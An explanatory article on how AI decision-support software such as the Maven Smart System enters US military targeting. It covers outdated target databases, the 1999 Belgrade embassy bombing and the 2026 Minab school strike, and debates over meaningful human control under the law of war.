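# AI in military targeting: outdated data, wrong strikes and meaningful human control

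## How a military target is chosen and where AI comes in

Military targeting means deciding what to attack, in what order and with which weapon. Armed forces have used computers for parts of this work for decades, and now also use artificial intelligence (AI) software that picks out vehicles and buildings in satellite images, merges reports from many sources on one screen and suggests what to strike. Its main attraction is speed. With one such program, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work in 2022 that had taken 2,000 people during the Iraq war in 2003, according to Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) in *Beyond Targeting*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET).

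Speed is also the main worry. On 28 February 2026, as the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' school in Minab, killing at least 165 children, teachers and parents. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, a preliminary US military inquiry concluded that American forces were probably responsible and that they had relied on an old record, which still listed the building as part of a naval base. Following one target through the US system shows how an old record can lead to a strike.

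### A fixed target, step by step

Suppose US intelligence receives a report that an enemy navy stores missiles in a warehouse by a harbour. If the warehouse held only rice for the town, the reason to attack it would disappear. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), a general targeting manual for all the US services, defines a target as something that performs a function for the adversary and that commanders are considering for attack or other action. (NATO has a broader definition, and the United States has reserved the right to keep its own.) Nearly everything that follows depends on knowing what the building is for, which is hard to see from above. The U.S. Air Force acknowledges in *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* that working out a target's function can often involve "speculation".

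At this stage, image-recognition programs can count the trucks at the gate and flag differences between this week's satellite picture and last month's. Language models can translate intercepted messages and cut a stack of reports down to a page. *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional walk-through by Airwars, describes algorithms flagging twelve sites of unusual activity in a month. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm in war, describes the technology as already in use in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. Trucks are normal at a warehouse, and Airwars warns that such programs may struggle to tell a threat from ordinary change.

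Analysts then open a record for the site in the official target database. Each entry has a "basic encyclopedia" number, and military agencies and commands must maintain the intelligence behind it, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026). The record holds a name, coordinates, a code for the building's function, a description and the sources. Later, specialists add an aimpoint, the exact latitude, longitude and elevation that the weapon should hit. Only certified analysts may measure it. The aimpoint can be accurate to the metre even if the building no longer has any connection to the navy. Old information has troubled US targeting since at least 1999, when US aircraft mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

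Intelligence agencies then vet the target by checking the evidence behind the record. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Target Development Standards* (2016) lists nine things to check, including the site's identity, location, function and sourcing. The CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handles satellite imagery, each vote to concur, concur with comments, disagree or abstain. They vote only on whether the warehouse is used as the record describes, not on whether to attack it, and a vote against does not bind the commander. Software can help by gathering the reports for each agency and pointing out where they conflict.

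The agencies that vet targets normally have ten working days to answer a request, or 48 hours if it is urgent, and commands should send about 20 targets at a time. US and Israeli forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in the first four days of the Iran campaign (Völkerrechtsblog, *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike*, 2026), which would make about 100 batches. This is only a rough indication of the vetting load, because US officials had been preparing targets in Iran for years.

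Commanders may also skip vetting. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised strongly against doing so. By 2018 they described vetting as an optional step for targets at high risk of "mischaracterization" or with a possible civilian use as well as a military one. They reasoned that agencies would have less time for doubtful cases if they had to vet everything. But somebody must first notice that a case is doubtful, and an outdated record looks like any other record of a naval building.

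Validation follows vetting and includes the legal review. A legal adviser checks the proposed target against the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when forces may fire). A senior officer then decides whether to add it to the target list, with or without restrictions. Staff also consult the no-strike list of protected places, such as schools and hospitals. Software can compare coordinates with that list instantly, but it will not flag a school that nobody has entered. Likewise, Just Security points out that a legal review that starts from an outdated classification will not reveal the mistake.

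Because intelligence goes out of date, the rules have each command with a targeting mission set a cut-off date for the intelligence behind its targets. When the intelligence passes that date, the target should come off the list and be vetted and validated again before it returns. General Alexus Grynkewich, who commands US forces in Europe, told Congress in March 2026 that staffs look at new images and "refresh the intelligence on a recurring basis", The Independent reported. Two gaps remain, at least in the 2016 rules. The Joint Chiefs of Staff let each command decide how long the cut-off is. They also told staffs to monitor listed targets continually. But staffs re-vet a target still within its cut-off only after observing a significant change in its function, so a change at a site nobody is watching does not trigger re-vetting.

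Planners now match a weapon to the warehouse. They enter the building's size, shape and hardness, along with the height and angle from which the weapon will arrive, and computer models predict the damage. This software is old and uses physics and test data. Trained staff separately estimate the harm to civilians nearby. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the decision goes up to the defense secretary or the president. Human Rights Watch's *Iran US School Attack Findings Show Need for Reform Accountability* (2026) credits US forces with improving this work in recent years, for instance by adding teams that advise on the civilian surroundings. But the estimate also starts from the record, so if the record describes a naval store, staff will expect few civilians inside.

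The commander then approves a ranked list of targets and issues orders. For aircraft, planning and coordination take 72 hours. AI can rank the targets, pair them with available units and draft the orders, and Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco argue that it could shorten this time considerably. Before the strike, staff should check again that the target is where the plan puts it and still matters. If the target proves no longer lawful, they must cancel or suspend the attack. Afterwards, analysts assess the physical damage, whether the site can still function, how the weapon performed and what happened to civilians. Software can also compare images from before and after the strike. The results inform a recommendation on whether to strike again.

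### Targets that appear during operations

The warehouse is a deliberate target, one that planners chose and prepared in advance. The military uses the term dynamic targeting for handling targets that turn up during operations. The distinction depends on how early planners identify the target, and the U.S. Air Force warns against equating "deliberate" with fixed sites and "dynamic" with moving ones. A truck convoy can be a deliberate target if planners know its route early enough, and a building can be a dynamic one if they learn how it is being used only after operations have begun.

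Dynamic targeting compresses the later part of the process into six steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, decide how to attack it, carry out the attack, and assess the result. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for the same diligence as in deliberate targeting but accept that staff may know less about the target at the time of the strike.

In the Airwars story, a phone enters an area under surveillance around a disused community centre and sends a text message. A program translates it from a dialect the analyst can't read, and the words "launching soon" set off an emergency procedure. Other software has scored the phone's registered owner seven out of ten for likely membership of the enemy army, just enough to count as a member. The analyst has three minutes to go through social media posts, call records and camera sightings, skips some of them and confirms the score. The story is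 an illustration by critics and isn't evidence of how often such things happen, but it shows how several uncertain guesses can pile up before anyone has time to question any of them.

Time pressure is usually no excuse for a mistake about a fixed site such as a warehouse, because the site will still be there tomorrow and analysts may have had years to recheck it. If haste is the problem, it comes from the pace that commanders set for the campaign.

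### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

Most of the software described so far consists of decision-support systems, which gather information and suggest or rank targets, while a person orders the attack. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six functions of these systems: they take in all kinds of data, extract what each user needs, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that carry out a decision, give many users the same view of the situation and connect directly to other military systems. The best-known American example is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the Iran campaign.

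Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. This definition does not depend on how sophisticated the software is. Early Tomahawk missiles steered themselves by comparing the ground below with a stored map, but they were not autonomous weapons because people had already chosen their targets.

People in the field describe the human role by its position relative to a "loop" of sensing, deciding and acting:

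- **In the loop:** a person must approve each attack before it happens. An officer who approves a strike on a site that Maven has suggested is in the loop.
- **On the loop:** the system acts by itself unless a supervising person stops it. Operators can set the Patriot air-defence system to fire at incoming missiles and aircraft automatically while they watch.
- **Out of the loop:** nobody approves the attack or stands ready to stop it. The usual example is Israel's Harpy, a drone that circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar and then dives into it.

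Governments are still arguing over how much human control the law should require. The US military says a person stays in the loop when it uses decision-support systems. In March 2026, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, which ran the Iran campaign, said, "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot."

Critics don't necessarily dispute that, but they object to what happens before the final decision. *AI Decision Support Systems*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that these systems have escaped scrutiny because policymakers wrongly presume that they preserve human judgement. Software has already narrowed the options by the time a person looks at the screen, and its recommendations are hard to check independently under time pressure. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 likewise warned that human approval may not ensure control (Oliverio,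 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Cooper and the critics could both be right, because a person can make every final decision and still have no practical way of telling a good suggestion from a bad one.

### What the law requires

The main treaty on the subject is Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, adopted in 1977. Four of its duties matter most here.

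Article 48 sets out the rule of distinction, which requires forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian buildings from military ones, and to attack only military targets. Article 51 forbids attacks aimed at civilians and attacks that strike military and civilian targets without distinction. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which makes an attack unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Article 57 requires verification, meaning that those who plan an attack must do everything feasible to confirm that the target is military. It also requires precautions, such as choosing weapons and methods that spare civilians and calling off an attack once it becomes clear that the target is civilian.

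The United States, Israel and Iran have never ratified the Protocol, but states can also be bound by custom, meaning rules that states generally follow because they regard them as law. The International Committee of the Red Cross's 2005 study of customary law counted all four duties as custom. Just Security describes both article 57 and the Protocol's definition of a military objective in article 52 as binding custom. That definition depends on "the circumstances ruling at the time". The Joint Chiefs of Staff's manual quotes it and gives the example of a school that enemy troops occupy. The troops make the school a military objective, but it may stop being one when they leave, so a building's past use can't justify an attack today.

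There is still disagreement about what the duties demand, including how they apply to honest mistakes. Under the stricter reading that Just Security sets out, the target must in fact be military, and a sincere but careless belief does not make the attack lawful. The United States asks whether the commander acted on a reasonable, good-faith view of the information available at the time. Even under the American reading, a belief is hard to call reasonable if nobody checked a ten-year-old record.

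Another disagreement is over the word "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances, given the time, information and technical means at hand. If software can put a recent picture of the warehouse on the screen within seconds, armed forces that bought it for its speed will find it difficult to argue that they had no time to look. Völkerrechtsblog goes further and argues that commanders who rely on such a system must also check that it is reliable. That is a scholar's proposal for how to read article 57, which does not mention software.

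### Where an error can enter

Errors can enter through the data, through the software's inference or through the human decision.

If the navy sold the warehouse to a grocery wholesaler four years ago and nobody has updated the record, every program may work as its makers intended and still show the commander a missile store. The record is stale data, meaning that it was right when someone entered it but no longer is. Armies relied on stale data long before AI, but Völkerrechtsblog notes that software can carry an outdated entry through the process faster, and a neat display may make it seem more credible.

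Now suppose that the record is up to date but the software mistakes the wholesaler's refrigeration units for missile canisters. This is an error of inference, and newer images won't fix it. CSET's *AI for Military Decision-Making* explains that AI systems tend to fail in settings that differ from their training data, and data from actual wars are scarce. Forecasts of human behavior are less reliable than forecasts based on physical laws, which is a reason to trust a model of a bomb's blast more than a score for a person's loyalty.

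The human decision can fail even when the information is good, for example if an officer approves a strike on a lawful target while the street outside is full of shoppers. A more common worry is that people will miss an error that began elsewhere, either because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, or because they have too little time. Training may help with the bias, but lack of time needs a different remedy.

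A targeting error can have more than one cause. Marta Bo, a researcher at the Asser Institute in The Hague, points out in the institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that planners can choose which datasets a targeting platform uses, and that such platforms include functions to flag old information. If planners configure those functions badly and an old record gets through without a warning, people are responsible for both the stale data and the missing warning. Bo would treat that as a breach of the duty to take precautions, committed before anyone had looked at a particular target.

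## The US target database and the Chinese embassy in Belgrade

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), the official US store of target records. It is also where US agencies record what they know about other countries' armed forces and infrastructure. According to *Defense Intelligence* (2020), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), MIDB feeds hundreds of other intelligence, planning and operations systems, including programs that targeting staffs use every day. A wrong entry in MIDB can therefore spread to many other systems.

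### How a record goes out of date

Accounts of MIDB's age differ. GAO said in 2020 that it was over 20 years old, while Breaking Defense (2023) and Katrina Manson of Bloomberg date it to the 1980s. (ИноСМИ published a Russian translation of Manson's June 2026 investigation as *Обо всем знали* (2026).) MIDB dates from a time when people entered all data by hand, and they largely still do. GAO found that it could not use machine learning or automation and contained no publicly available information. If a navy hands a building to a school and the school posts sports day photographs online, MIDB does not change until an analyst finds out and edits the record.

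An analyst who learns of a change may not be allowed to update the database entry. Only certain organisations may create or change records, each in its own subject area. They include defense intelligence agencies, the intelligence centres of the armed services and the regional commands. Others, such as the agency that handles satellite imagery, contribute source material. The analyst may therefore have to report the change to someone who is allowed to correct the entry, and that person must then find time to do it.

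Analysts also write notes on satellite images, but at least two of the databases holding these notes have never been connected to the official target database, according to Manson's sources. One analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab went into a separate system of this kind and never reached commanders. An unpublished Pentagon targeting manual, revised in April 2026, acknowledges that targeting work happens at many levels and in many places at once, with no single system connecting it, and instructs staffs not to rely on local databases.

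Regular reviews should catch what the analysts' notes miss, but a reviewer can look at a site and leave the old entry alone. *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets* (2026), by a former intelligence officer who served in the 1999 Kosovo air war, explains that after hundreds of targets it takes discipline to examine the next one afresh, and that leaving an existing assessment unchanged is easier than disputing it. The officer also suspects that US planners had filed the whole Minab compound under one number, with separate aimpoints for the buildings inside, though the essay acknowledges that this is speculation. Such a record would be particularly hard to correct, because if one building became a school and the rest stayed a naval base, the entry "naval base" would still be mostly true.

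### The bombing of 7 May 1999

The best-documented database failure in US targeting happened long before anyone used AI for this work. In spring 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days over its repression in Kosovo. Around midnight on 7 May, an American B-2 bomber dropped five 2,000-pound satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in New Belgrade, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring 20 embassy staff. The bombs hit exactly where planners had aimed them, but the planners had wrongly listed the building as the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, which bought equipment for the Yugoslav military.

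The US government gave two long explanations of the bombing, which agree on almost everything. Under Secretary of State Thomas Pickering delivered the first in Beijing on 17 June, and the State Department later released it (Pickering, in *State Dept. Report on Accidental Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). CIA director George Tenet gave the second in testimony to a House committee on 22 July (CIA, *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing*, 1999).

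CIA officers began considering the directorate as a target in March. The Independent reported at the time that it was the only target of the war that the CIA nominated. Tenet admitted that the agency had no procedural guidelines for its officers. The officers had a street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but guided bombs need coordinates. An intelligence officer in Washington consulted three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997, but none marked the directorate.

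The officer therefore estimated the location from buildings that the maps did mark. Two hotels and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, whose street numbers the officer knew, stood about a mile to the east. The officer drew parallel lines from them across to Bulevar Umetnosti and carried the numbers over, assuming that parallel streets in New Belgrade shared the same numbering. They didn't, and the method led to the embassy, about 300 metres from the real directorate. The US military teaches this technique for getting a rough fix on a distant point, but Pickering called it "totally inappropriate for precision targeting".

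The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file sent to the military included no warning that the location was an estimate. Reviewers at US European Command and the Joint Staff assumed the location was accurate and focused on the target's military value, the best way to attack it and the risk to its surroundings.

Up to this point, the error came from human inference. Outdated data added to it when staff checked the coordinates against several databases for nearby embassies, hospitals or schools. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but every database that listed the embassy still placed it in Old Belgrade, about four miles away, so the check raised no concerns. Satellite pictures showed no flags or seals. Nobody had entered the new address in the databases, although it was in the phone book, American officials had visited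 the building, and a 1997 intelligence report had mentioned the address in passing.

Checking several databases did not catch the outdated address because the agencies had not built the target list and the "no-hit" list of protected places independently, and the address had passed from one to the other. European Command's own check was even weaker. It compared the coordinates on the target sheet with what an analyst from the government's mapping agency had put into the database, so it was comparing two copies of the same entry, which would match even if the entry was wrong. Both Tenet and Pickering described this check as circular.

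One intelligence officer suspected that the target was the wrong building, but not that it was an embassy. The officer had come across the nomination by chance and remembered reading years earlier that the directorate was a block away. On 4 May the officer called the task force in Naples, and that evening found information that supported the suspicion, but left for two days of training without passing it on. Back in the office on 7 May, the officer learned that the building was on that night's list and called Naples again, but the aircraft was already on its way. People in Europe later said they had understood the officer to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate target belonging to the directorate. The officer's doubts never reached a senior manager who could have stopped the strike.

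Tenet said nobody had updated the address because the databases exist to catalogue targets, and embassies are not targets. Keeping records current was also among the first jobs that agencies cut when money or staff ran short, and those who did the work found it unrewarding. Tenet blamed the agencies for having moved people from basic record-keeping to current operations for too long, not an overall lack of resources.

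In response, DIA and the mapping agency set up a rapid procedure for critical updates. The US government said that all its agencies would report whenever a foreign embassy moved or opened, and that it would ask other governments to help locate their buildings in future conflicts. Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre promised changes to targeting procedures (Hamre (1999), in *Defense's Hamre on Inadvertent Bombing of Chinese Embassy*). These measures would have helped in Belgrade, where a correct address would have exposed the mistake, but they would have done less to protect a school because no foreign ministry would have reported its move.

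The Chinese government rejected the American explanation. Pickering had anticipated this and argued that the United States had no motive, because it needed China's support at the UN to end the Kosovo crisis. He also argued that plotters could not have arranged the errors, which arose in three separate areas, some as early as 1997. This is a good argument against a conspiracy if the facts are accepted, but Beijing had only the American account of them. Early American statements had not helped. Three days after the bombing, officials at the Department of Defense's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing* had stressed an outdated 1997 map and the old address in the databases. Pickering later conceded that some early statements were "confused and contradictory" and that the map was only part of the story. Still, the final accounts are detailed and consistent, and in them American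 officials admit embarrassing failures.

### Backlogs since Belgrade

Tenet had said that keeping databases current for cities around the world was impossible. Events over the next two decades suggest that agencies updated records mainly when a crisis forced them to. A former senior intelligence official told Manson that in the mid-2010s some target records for low-priority places where US forces had little experience, such as Syria, were 10 to 20 years out of date. Intelligence staff worked double shifts and weekends to update them by hand.

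Similarly, when relations between the US and North Korea deteriorated sharply in 2017, US agencies spent more than a year updating several thousand outdated targets with new satellite images and other intelligence. At the pace of the Iran campaign, an armed force strikes targets much faster than it can update their records, so most of the checking has to happen before a war.

That requires people. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, described targeting as a dying career field that had declined during two decades of counterterrorism. By 2017 he could barely find anyone to fill the jobs, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. A former official quoted by TribLive in March 2026 said that people at the Pentagon knew the no-strike list was out of date, and that work on updating it stopped after Defense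 Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible. If so, the weakness that kept the list from preventing the embassy strike in 1999 had returned or was never fixed.

### An illustration of how records age

A small yearly rate of change adds up. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic and are not an estimate for MIDB.

If 1% of sites change use each year and nobody updates the database, then of 1,000 records that were all correct when analysts entered them, 990 are still correct after one year and about 980 after two. Each year 99% of the remaining correct records stay correct, so after *t* years the correct share is 0.99^t and the outdated share is 1 − 0.99^t. About 68 of the 1,000 records are outdated after seven years and 96 after ten.

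The result depends heavily on the yearly rate:

| Sites changing use each year | Outdated after 7 years | After 10 years | After 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 34 of 1,000 | 49 | 95 |
| 1% | 68 | 96 | 182 |
| 3% | 192 | 263 | 456 |

The formula assumes that every site is equally likely to change in any year and that none changes back. In practice, changes come in clusters, for example when a government closes several bases after a war. Records also differ in age, because analysts check important sites more often. Outdated records will therefore tend to be concentrated among sites that nobody thought important, as they were in Syria.

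Only some changes make a site civilian. If a navy turns a missile store into a vehicle depot, the record is wrong but the building may still be a lawful target. If one change in ten produced a school, clinic or other civilian site, about 10 of the 1,000 ten-year-old records would describe a civilian place as a military one. Vetting might catch some of those 10 before a strike, and commanders would never attack others. But someone reading only the records couldn't tell the 10 from the other 990.

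Regular checks help a great deal in this example. If analysts recheck every record every two years and spot every change, the outdated share never rises above about 2%. Agencies understandably put off this work, which requires 500 checks a year for each 1,000 records, in peacetime, on sites that US forces will probably never attack.

### The replacement that keeps slipping

In 2018 DIA began developing a new system to handle this workload, the Machine-Assisted Analytic Rapid-Repository System (MARS). Inside Defense reported that Lieutenant General Robert Ashley, then DIA's director, wanted a first working version within three years, preferably two. In November 2020 GAO found that MARS was still an experimental demonstration. DIA had released a basic version of the infrastructure module, one of five planned.

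The schedule for replacing MIDB kept slipping. In November 2023 Ashley's successor, Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, expected MARS to enter operational use in spring 2024 and be fully operational in 2025, according to Breaking Defense. The head of the MARS programme later gave early 2026 as the date for full operation, after which DIA would retire MIDB (Defense Daily's *DIA's New Military Intelligence Platform Nearing Full Operational Capability*). In June 2026, four months after the Minab strike, Manson still described the replacement as a plan. The Decoder reported that it was years behind schedule and that DIA did not directly address the delay when Bloomberg asked. It is unclear whether DIA has since completed the switch.

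GAO had identified several risks to MARS. Hundreds of existing systems would have to work with it, and the Joint Staff estimated that modernising just three targeting systems to use all its features would cost $155 million. The technology for automating the data work, and for checking the algorithms in a way analysts could follow, was immature. Berrier told AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, that more funding would speed up MARS, but he would have put a secure communications network ahead of it if forced to choose. Each delay prolonged the use of MIDB, to which DIA planned no significant upgrades.

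MARS could help with outdated data. Its designers intend it to take in large volumes of information automatically, including public sources that MIDB lacks. Future users also asked to see activity at a site over time, which might show that a supposed naval building fills up at eight every morning and empties in the early afternoon.

MARS could also introduce new mistakes. DIA wants to let anyone in defense intelligence add or update records, which would remove one of the obstacles that keep MIDB out of date. But GAO could not establish how DIA would check all those entries in good time, and a wrong correction can be as dangerous as a missing one. Old records also need care when they move to MARS, because reformatting a ten-year-old entry does not update the information in it.

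### Software that reads an old record

A program that ranks targets from database records normally treats an entry the same way whether an analyst checked it last week or in 2016. The age of the evidence affects the ranking only if the designers made the program use it. They also decide whether the officer using the program can see that age. A language model that summarizes the file may leave out the date.

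Adding a date to a record means choosing which one to show, because a record can have several. An analyst might confirm an entry in 2025 based on a picture taken in 2018. If the screen shows only the date of the last review, the entry will appear to date from 2025. For a strike, the relevant date is that of the newest evidence of how the building is used.

Faster software puts more wrong records in front of people in a given time, although the share of records that are wrong stays the same. In the illustration, 96 of the 1,000 ten-year-old records are outdated. A staff that prepares 20 targets a day will work through them in 50 days and meet about two outdated ones a day. If software prepares all 1,000 in one day, the same staff will have one day to notice all 96.

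Adding more software does not necessarily improve the check. If one program proposes a site from the target database and another clears it against a no-strike list with the same gaps, their agreement is as weak a confirmation as the agreement between databases was in Belgrade. A useful check needs a separate source, such as a recent image, a public map or somebody who knows the town. Software can make comparisons of this kind, but somebody still has to act on the result.

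In *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence*, Cohen reported for CNN in July 2026 that US databases had flagged intelligence on potential Iranian targets as severely out of date before the Iran campaign. According to Cohen's sources, senior commanders bypassed the warnings because they were in a hurry to supply targets for the start of the war.

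## Project Maven, from Somalia to Iran

Those commanders were using the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a much smaller project to help analysts watch drone video. Stanley (2026), the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House committee that in 2017 analysts typically spent sixteen hours a day looking for small anomalies in drone footage. Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel, proposed using software to scan the footage first. A colleague of his paid a start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified footage, and in a demonstration the model marked a particular object with a white dot whenever it appeared. The demonstration persuaded Robert Work, then deputy defense secretary, to approve Project Maven in April 2017. Kraus (2026), in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, takes this history from *Project Maven*, a book by Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who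 also investigated the target database.

The technique is called computer vision. People label the objects in thousands of images. A program learns from these which patterns of pixels go with "truck" or "person", and then marks similar patterns in new footage. An analyst can learn from a correct label that there is a truck on the road, but not who is driving it or why.

Maven reached US special operations forces at Baledogle airfield in Somalia in December 2017. In Hendrix's interview *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (2026), Manson says the team chose Somalia partly because a failure there would cause less trouble, and partly because somebody on the project knew a commander. The software examined each frame of video separately, so its labels flickered as it found an object in one frame and lost it in the next. It also marked everything in sight. The operators soon disconnected it.

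The Maven team then sent someone who understood drone analysis to work alongside them and adjust the display. They had to decide, for instance, whether to mark a person with an outline or a solid blob, which might hide a weapon on the person's shoulder. Opinions began to change during a live raid, when an algorithm spotted someone hiding in the bushes whom no human observer had seen.

### From Google to Palantir

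Google supplied some of the early algorithms, and Cukor also wanted the company to build a map to display their results. When Google employees learned of the work in 2018, they protested, and the company decided not to renew its contract. It also promised not to use AI for weapons or surveillance, but dropped that promise less than seven years later. The protest had less effect on the battlefield than its fame suggests, because Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work.

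For the map, Cukor turned to Palantir, a data-analysis company whose software was popular with US forces in Afghanistan. Palantir's prototype became the Maven Smart System. By then the project's aims had broadened, because faster object recognition did little to help analysts who, as Stanley described it, still had to switch between eight unconnected screens and paste the results into PowerPoint.

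The name Maven now covers two related things. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) took over the computer-vision models in 2022, while the Pentagon's AI office paid for the Maven Smart System and managed its text functions. In March 2026 Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that office to take over all oversight of the Smart System, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

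The system's big test came after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when the XVIII Airborne Corps used it to find Russian forces and pass their locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", a name that avoided calling them targets. The corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The software struggled at first with snow and tanks, so staff gathered more satellite pictures and had contractors retrain the algorithms overnight, Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). All US combatant commands now use the Smart System, and the Pentagon has extended it to supply chains and budgets, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026).

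### What happens on the screen

The Maven Smart System shows users a digital map that combines about 179 data feeds, including satellite and drone imagery, radar and intercepted signals. Blue outlines mark friendly forces and no-strike zones, according to Wikipedia's article *Project Maven*.

The user can click on an object to take its coordinates and propose it as a target. The system then suggests which unit is best placed to strike, which munitions to use and how much fuel the mission needs. According to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), the user assembles the strike by clicking, dragging and dropping, work that used to take hours or days. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* explains that in the version the XVIII Airborne Corps tested in its exercises, the request then went up the chain of command for approval.

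Much of this is data integration, which would be useful even without AI. Computer vision marks possible vehicles, ships or people in the imagery. Large language models came later. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Anthropic's language model Claude became part of the system in late 2024.

Accounts of Claude's work in the Iran campaign differ. Albergotti describes it as scanning and summarizing documents. Manson says language models were speeding up the steps that lead to a decision, not finding targets in imagery. Klare reports that commanders could use the combined system to list targets such as radar stations or missile batteries, rank them by importance, and get a new list within minutes once damage reports came in. Kane and Chaudhry (2026), in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, write that US Central Command used Claude through Maven to "generate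 and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

These accounts may be compatible, depending on what "generate" means. A language model can compile a list of 1,000 targets from existing records without having discovered any of them. The public evidence does not settle how many of the targets came about this way. (The Pentagon has since barred Anthropic over limits the company set on military uses of its models.)

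Human involvement has shrunk even where a person still gives the final approval. When Manson studied the system in 2023 and 2024, its developers counted six points at which people had taken part in a decision. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and people were becoming supervisors at another. An officer quoted in Manson's book described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." One officer's description can't show how often users accepted wrong suggestions.

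### How accurate is Maven?

Few accuracy figures have been published, and most are old. Defense One (2017) reported that during trials in the Middle East in December 2017, the software correctly identified people, cars and types of building about 60% of the time after a few days, and about 80% after little more than a week and several updates. It did worse in Somalia, where Kraus writes that more than half of the early detections were wrong. The first models' accuracy was below 30% in unfamiliar terrain and at times below 10%, according to Manson's book, as cited in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of reporting by The Intercept.

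These numbers are hard to compare because "accuracy" can mean the share of real objects that the software finds or the share of its detections that are correct. In a hypothetical example, 10 of 1,000 vehicles are tanks. A program finds 6 of them but mistakes 2% of the other 990 vehicles for tanks, causing about 20 false alarms. It has found 60% of the tanks, but only 6 of its roughly 26 detections are correct. When targets are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of detections because there are more ordinary vehicles to misidentify for each real target.

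The best-known comparison of Maven with people dates from 2024. Soldiers correctly identified tanks 84% of the time, while Maven did so about 60% of the time and 30% in snow, according to Bloomberg figures cited by The Kyiv Independent. The models tested are now at least two years old, so the figures are poor evidence about the software that US forces used in Iran.

Later official statements contain no comparable result. In *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, NGA credits Maven with improving its models "to meet or exceed human detection, classification, and tracking performance", but gives no figures. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then NGA's director, told GovCIO Media in *NGA Eyes Multimodal AI in Next Phase of Geospatial Analysis* that the agency had also moved from one model to many, each suited to different situations. That is a sensible response to a model that fails in snow. MeriTalk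 reported that in 2025 NGA was also running a scheme to accredit models for accuracy and reliability, and had accredited two, one of them from Maven. Whitworth did give The Cipher Brief a performance figure, but it was for speed; he said delays had improved by 80% in a year.

In September 2024, the inspectors general of the Pentagon and NGA began an independent evaluation of how effectively the agency had integrated Maven and supplied it to the military (DoD OIG's *Project Announcement* (2024)). They issued their report on 10 February 2026, 18 days before the Iran campaign began. The report and its only recommendation are classified, and the recommendation is still listed as open in the Department of War OIG's *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* (2026). No published results confirm that Maven now recognises tanks better than soldiers do,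 though it may well.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Supporters of military AI often argue that better recognition will spare civilians. On 18 November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept published an attempt to check this against results on the ground, Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026). The analysis uses Airwars' records of alleged US strikes in Somalia and compares the two years up to Maven's arrival in December 2017 with the two years after it. Bot Mutiny gives the totals, from which the deaths per strike follow:

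| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier rate of deaths per strike. The other 19 or so come from the rise in that rate.

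Maven could have contributed to both, since it was meant to find more targets and speed up strikes. But the Trump administration had already loosened the rules. In March 2017, nine months before Maven arrived, the president reportedly designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era restrictions (The Intercept (2019)). Forces had previously needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes. These changes could have led to more strikes and more dangerous ones even without new software.

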